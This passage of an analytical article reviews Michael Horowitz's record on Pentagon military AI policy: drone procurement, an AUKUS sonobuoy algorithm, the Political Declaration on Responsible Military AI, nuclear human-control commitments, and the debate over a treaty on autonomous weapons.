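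Supporters say the programme's real success was changing how the Pentagon buys things. T.S. Allen's best example was an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over. A year later it had several kinds, and the commander counted them among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. This is a real gain in adoption, though the evidence comes from the man who ran the programme.

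The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to a commentary in Defense One (2026). The group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. The administration requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys smaller attack drones. By 25 August 2026, its suppliers had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, and only three of the eleven had finished, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. So the Pentagon can now get thousands of drones, though late. But a pilot normally flies these first-person-view drones over a video link, so having more of them doesn't necessarily solve the jamming problem.

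On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which the department hopes to establish by 1 October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary legislation. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the services would also create job specialties and career paths for autonomous warfare. By the logic of Horowitz's book, those changes could matter as much as the money.

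### The sonobuoy algorithm

Horowitz's favourite example of AI outside weapons came from AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. All three countries fly the P-8, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines by dropping floating sensors called sonobuoys. They were developing an algorithm that would let each process data from the others' sonobuoys. He told CSIS that sharing software with allies could in some ways be easier than sharing traditional equipment.

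In May 2024, Breaking Defense reported from an interview with Horowitz that the three countries would field the algorithm by the end of the year. The article gives that date in the reporter's words and quotes Horowitz as saying the algorithm was "transitioning into the P-8 program".

In December 2023 Dstl, Britain's defence science laboratory, announced that British algorithms had processed data on US patrol aircraft for the first time. In September 2024 the three countries' leaders said they were "deploying" such algorithms, in a statement archived by the American Presidency Project. The US therefore probably made some use of them in 2024.

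The other two countries missed the date. According to the Australian Department of Defence, AI first flew on an Australian P-8 during an exercise in July 2025, when it helped the crew analyse undersea data. Britain still had not flown the algorithms on its own P-8s by June 2026, when a defence minister told Parliament that they were "planned to be flown" in the future. The minister's answer is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Boeing P-8* (2026). In the meantime, Britain was learning from its partners' use of the algorithms.

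## What international rules did he argue for?

Horowitz wanted other countries to adopt rules like the Pentagon's. The main attempt was the Political Declaration, which the State Department launched on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state, told the summit that the United States approached military AI "from the perspective of responsible speed", a phrase Horowitz had used in public nine months earlier.

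### What the declaration asks of states

The final text of the declaration dates from November 2023 and contains ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce it with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration.

States should make their armed forces adopt the principles, take steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within international law, and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons. They should minimise unintended bias, take appropriate care, and train people well enough that they do not simply defer to the machine. They should use methods and data that defence staff can audit, define each system's uses clearly, test systems throughout their lives, and build in safeguards such as a way to switch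 off one that behaves in unintended ways.

States that endorse the declaration promise to carry out these measures, release "appropriate information" about how they do so, and keep meeting with one another. The declaration creates no legal obligations and has no procedure for checking compliance. It covers all military AI, including payroll software. It bans no weapon and does not require a person to approve each attack.

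At the Sydney Dialogue in April 2023, Horowitz called the declaration a "non-binding international agreement" that built on more than a decade of Pentagon policy. He was right about its origins. Steene and Jenks trace its measure on bias to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, and they cite senior review under Directive 3000.09 as an example of the oversight it calls for. But it was premature to call the declaration an agreement, since no other country publicly signed the February version, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024).

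The United States found its first co-signatories for the revised version in November. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the original provisions, and several of them had changed:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Nothing |
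| Human judgment | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
| Audits | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
| Misbehaving systems | Build in the ability to disengage or deactivate them | Have appropriate safeguards, with deactivation as one example |
| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to exports of military AI | Nothing |
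| Protecting civilians | Comply with international humanitarian law | Also consider using AI to protect civilians better |

Most of these changes made the declaration easier to sign. The cut to the language on human judgment is surprising, because "appropriate levels of human judgment" is the Pentagon's own standard and Horowitz's whole explanation of the directive depends on it. Steene and Jenks do not explain the cut. The final text still says that trained personnel should make "context-informed judgments".

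### American leadership and "good governance"

In June 2023 Horowitz presented the declaration as part of American leadership. Clark reported him as saying that NATO's AI principles were very similar to the Pentagon's and that this was "not an accident". The two sets are similar, and the dates fit his account, since the Pentagon adopted its principles in February 2020 and NATO published its own in October 2021. But American influence is strongest in NATO, so NATO's agreement is weak evidence that other countries would follow.

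At CSIS in January 2024 he put less weight on leadership. He called the declaration "good governance" and said all countries should be able to support its norms, because nobody wants systems that behave unpredictably or raise the risk of miscalculation. He was proud that the endorsers were "not just the usual suspects". That was a fair description, since they included Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic, although more than half were European, according to CNAS.

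### Did Horowitz write it?

*Rules of Engagement* (Krueger, 2025), an article in the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, states that the declaration "was written by" Horowitz while he was deputy assistant secretary. The job title is wrong, because he was still director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the declaration was released in February 2023. Penn Global's website carries the same article, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

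Other accounts describe the declaration as a group effort. Steene and Jenks credit a number of civilians and military officers in the Defense and State Departments, along with allies and partners. Horowitz told CSIS that it was "really a collaboration" throughout the government. In *Perry World House Q&A* (Horowitz, 2024), an interview he gave days after leaving office, he said that "everything you accomplish, you do together", then listed the declaration among the highlights of his time at the Pentagon. He claimed a narrower role for himself, saying that an article he had co-authored at Penn was one of the declaration's inspirations.

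He was probably an important contributor, since his office handled this policy and some of the ideas were his. There is no independent evidence that he was the main author.

### Endorsements, and what became of the declaration

Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements on 1 November 2023. The number grew quickly at first:

- 47 later that month, according to Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*;
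- 51 in January 2024, by Horowitz's count at CSIS, which included the United States;
- 54 in March 2024;
- 58 on 27 November 2024, the latest available figure.

Ukraine and Israel were among the later endorsers, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024). Both were at war at the time, so the list included countries with a practical use for military AI.

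Russia and China never joined, and when Gregory Allen asked about them at CSIS, Horowitz said only that he hoped every country would sign. China had endorsed the first REAIM summit's looser call to action, so its refusal was not a rejection of voluntary texts in general. Analysts told Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post in November 2023 that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options.

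Horowitz also announced that endorsing states might hold a plenary meeting in the first half of 2024. They met on 19 and 20 March, when 161 representatives of 60 countries took part in person or online, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024). South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands were among those that described how they were applying the principles. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), participants planned working groups on accountability, oversight and assurance, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs.

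This work stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement, but it no longer promotes the declaration. In October 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to endorse the outcome of the third REAIM summit, in Spain. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 endorsers among the 85 states that attended, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document.

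Horowitz now treats the American effort as over. That month, he and Kahn wrote *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* in a personal capacity for the Council on Foreign Relations. They suggested that REAIM could take over some of the training and advice "previously done" under the declaration, and they wanted middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea to lead.

### Nuclear weapons

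At CSIS, Horowitz said that under the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, humans must be involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had jointly committed to this in 2022, and he invited all other nuclear-armed states to do the same. When Allen asked whether China or Russia had signalled a similar policy, Horowitz said he could not comment and would not know.

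He did not mention in that answer that the United States had dropped a similar commitment from its own declaration two months earlier. The most likely reason the United States dropped it is that other states would not agree to it, since CNAS urged Washington to "push for consensus" on the missing nuclear provision.

The idea came up again in September 2024 at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. Its non-binding document called for human control and involvement in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune (2024). China did not endorse it, and Just Security names the nuclear language as the main reason.

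Two months later, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than the declaration's original wording, which also covered actions that inform the decision. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a strike in response, a human would still have made the decision. The Lima statement therefore doesn't cover one of the more plausible ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war.

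Nuclear-armed states have resisted going further. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS. Horowitz has since served on the Global Commission on REAIM, according to Doha Forum's *Prof. Michael C. Horowitz*. In September 2025 the commission recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, though he may not have favoured every recommendation in its report. In office he had asked only for political commitments.

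### Talks with China

Horowitz told CSIS that the Pentagon wanted more contact between the U.S. and Chinese militaries to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to resume military talks and to hold separate talks about AI safety. Horowitz welcomed both, and said of the AI talks that "wherever the substance of those conversation leads" would be a good thing. He did not propose an agenda or a specific agreement.

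The two governments have continued to discuss AI under President Trump. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this. Without a text, it is unclear whether a human would have to approve a strike or only authorise the mission.

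### Is American policy more transparent?

In June 2023 Horowitz said that some of America's competitors were "a lot less transparent" about their policies on military AI and autonomous weapons. According to Clark's report, he also said that all Pentagon policy on AI and emerging technology is publicly available.

This is largely true of the main policy texts. Anyone can read Directive 3000.09, the ethical principles and the responsible AI strategy, and critics such as Human Rights Watch have cited the directive's exact wording when criticizing it. But "all" is too strong, since the Defense Planning Guidance is classified. He may well have been right about competitors, but Clark's report gives no examples of their policies.

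The Pentagon is much less open about how it applies the rules than about the rules themselves, especially in senior review. After the CSIS event, DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration* noted that Horowitz had again not commented on whether specific weapons had faced review. Steene and Jenks explain that the declaration's measure on audits likewise gives no one outside a country's defence establishment the right to inspect a system. Outsiders therefore mostly cannot check whether the United States keeps its public commitments.

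### Voluntary norms or a treaty?

Many states and campaigners wanted a treaty instead. In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for one by 2026. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and it would regulate the rest. A Stop Killer Robots official called the US declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law.

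The disagreement is partly about whether autonomy itself is the problem. At CSIS, Allen asked what it would mean if Russia or Ukraine used autonomous weapons. Horowitz said Washington would probably have concerns about a Russian one because of how Russia was using technology in its invasion, "not inherently because it was autonomous". He also said the United States fields only weapons it believes can comply with international humanitarian law. In his view, a weapon that can never be used lawfully is already unacceptable, and the lawfulness of any other weapon depends on how people use it.

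The remaining case is a weapon that could comply with the law but selects its targets without human control. Treaty supporters object to it partly on grounds of responsibility, an argument Stanciuc (2026) states in the title ‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’. Horowitz answers that the commander who authorised the attack remains accountable. That is a good answer for a short, well-defined mission, but a weaker one when the commander could not reasonably have foreseen what the weapon would attack. A treaty could set limits for such cases in advance.

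The Biden administration replied that existing law already covers these weapons and that states mainly need guidance on applying it. In May 2023 the United States and six allies proposed draft articles on that basis, but the UN expert group on autonomous weapons did not adopt them. Horowitz and Kahn later added the practical objection that the UN talks move at a "glacial pace" and risk losing touch with what militaries are doing. Humanitarian groups also say that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy (Foulkes, 2026, *Killer robots*), but they see this as a reason to adopt binding rules sooner.

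The declaration's history is the best evidence that supporters of a treaty have. Horowitz said the norms would help many countries develop military AI responsibly. The plenary shows that some governments were working on policies, but there is no public evidence that the declaration changed how any military built or used a weapon. Its sponsor then lost interest within two years. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but the major military powers could refuse to join it.

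Opponents of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons have so far prevented one from being negotiated. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In September 2026, American and Russian opposition made diplomats doubt that the talks would succeed (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). By the middle of the convention's review conference in November, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

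The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. The talks will continue until 2028.

Treaty supporters could now turn to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Just Security predicted early in 2026 that there would be loud calls for this if the conference fell short. But the United States has moved further from shared rules since Horowitz left. When it voted against the 2025 resolution on responsible military AI, it warned of "a global governance regime", although the resolution arranged only three days of informal discussion.
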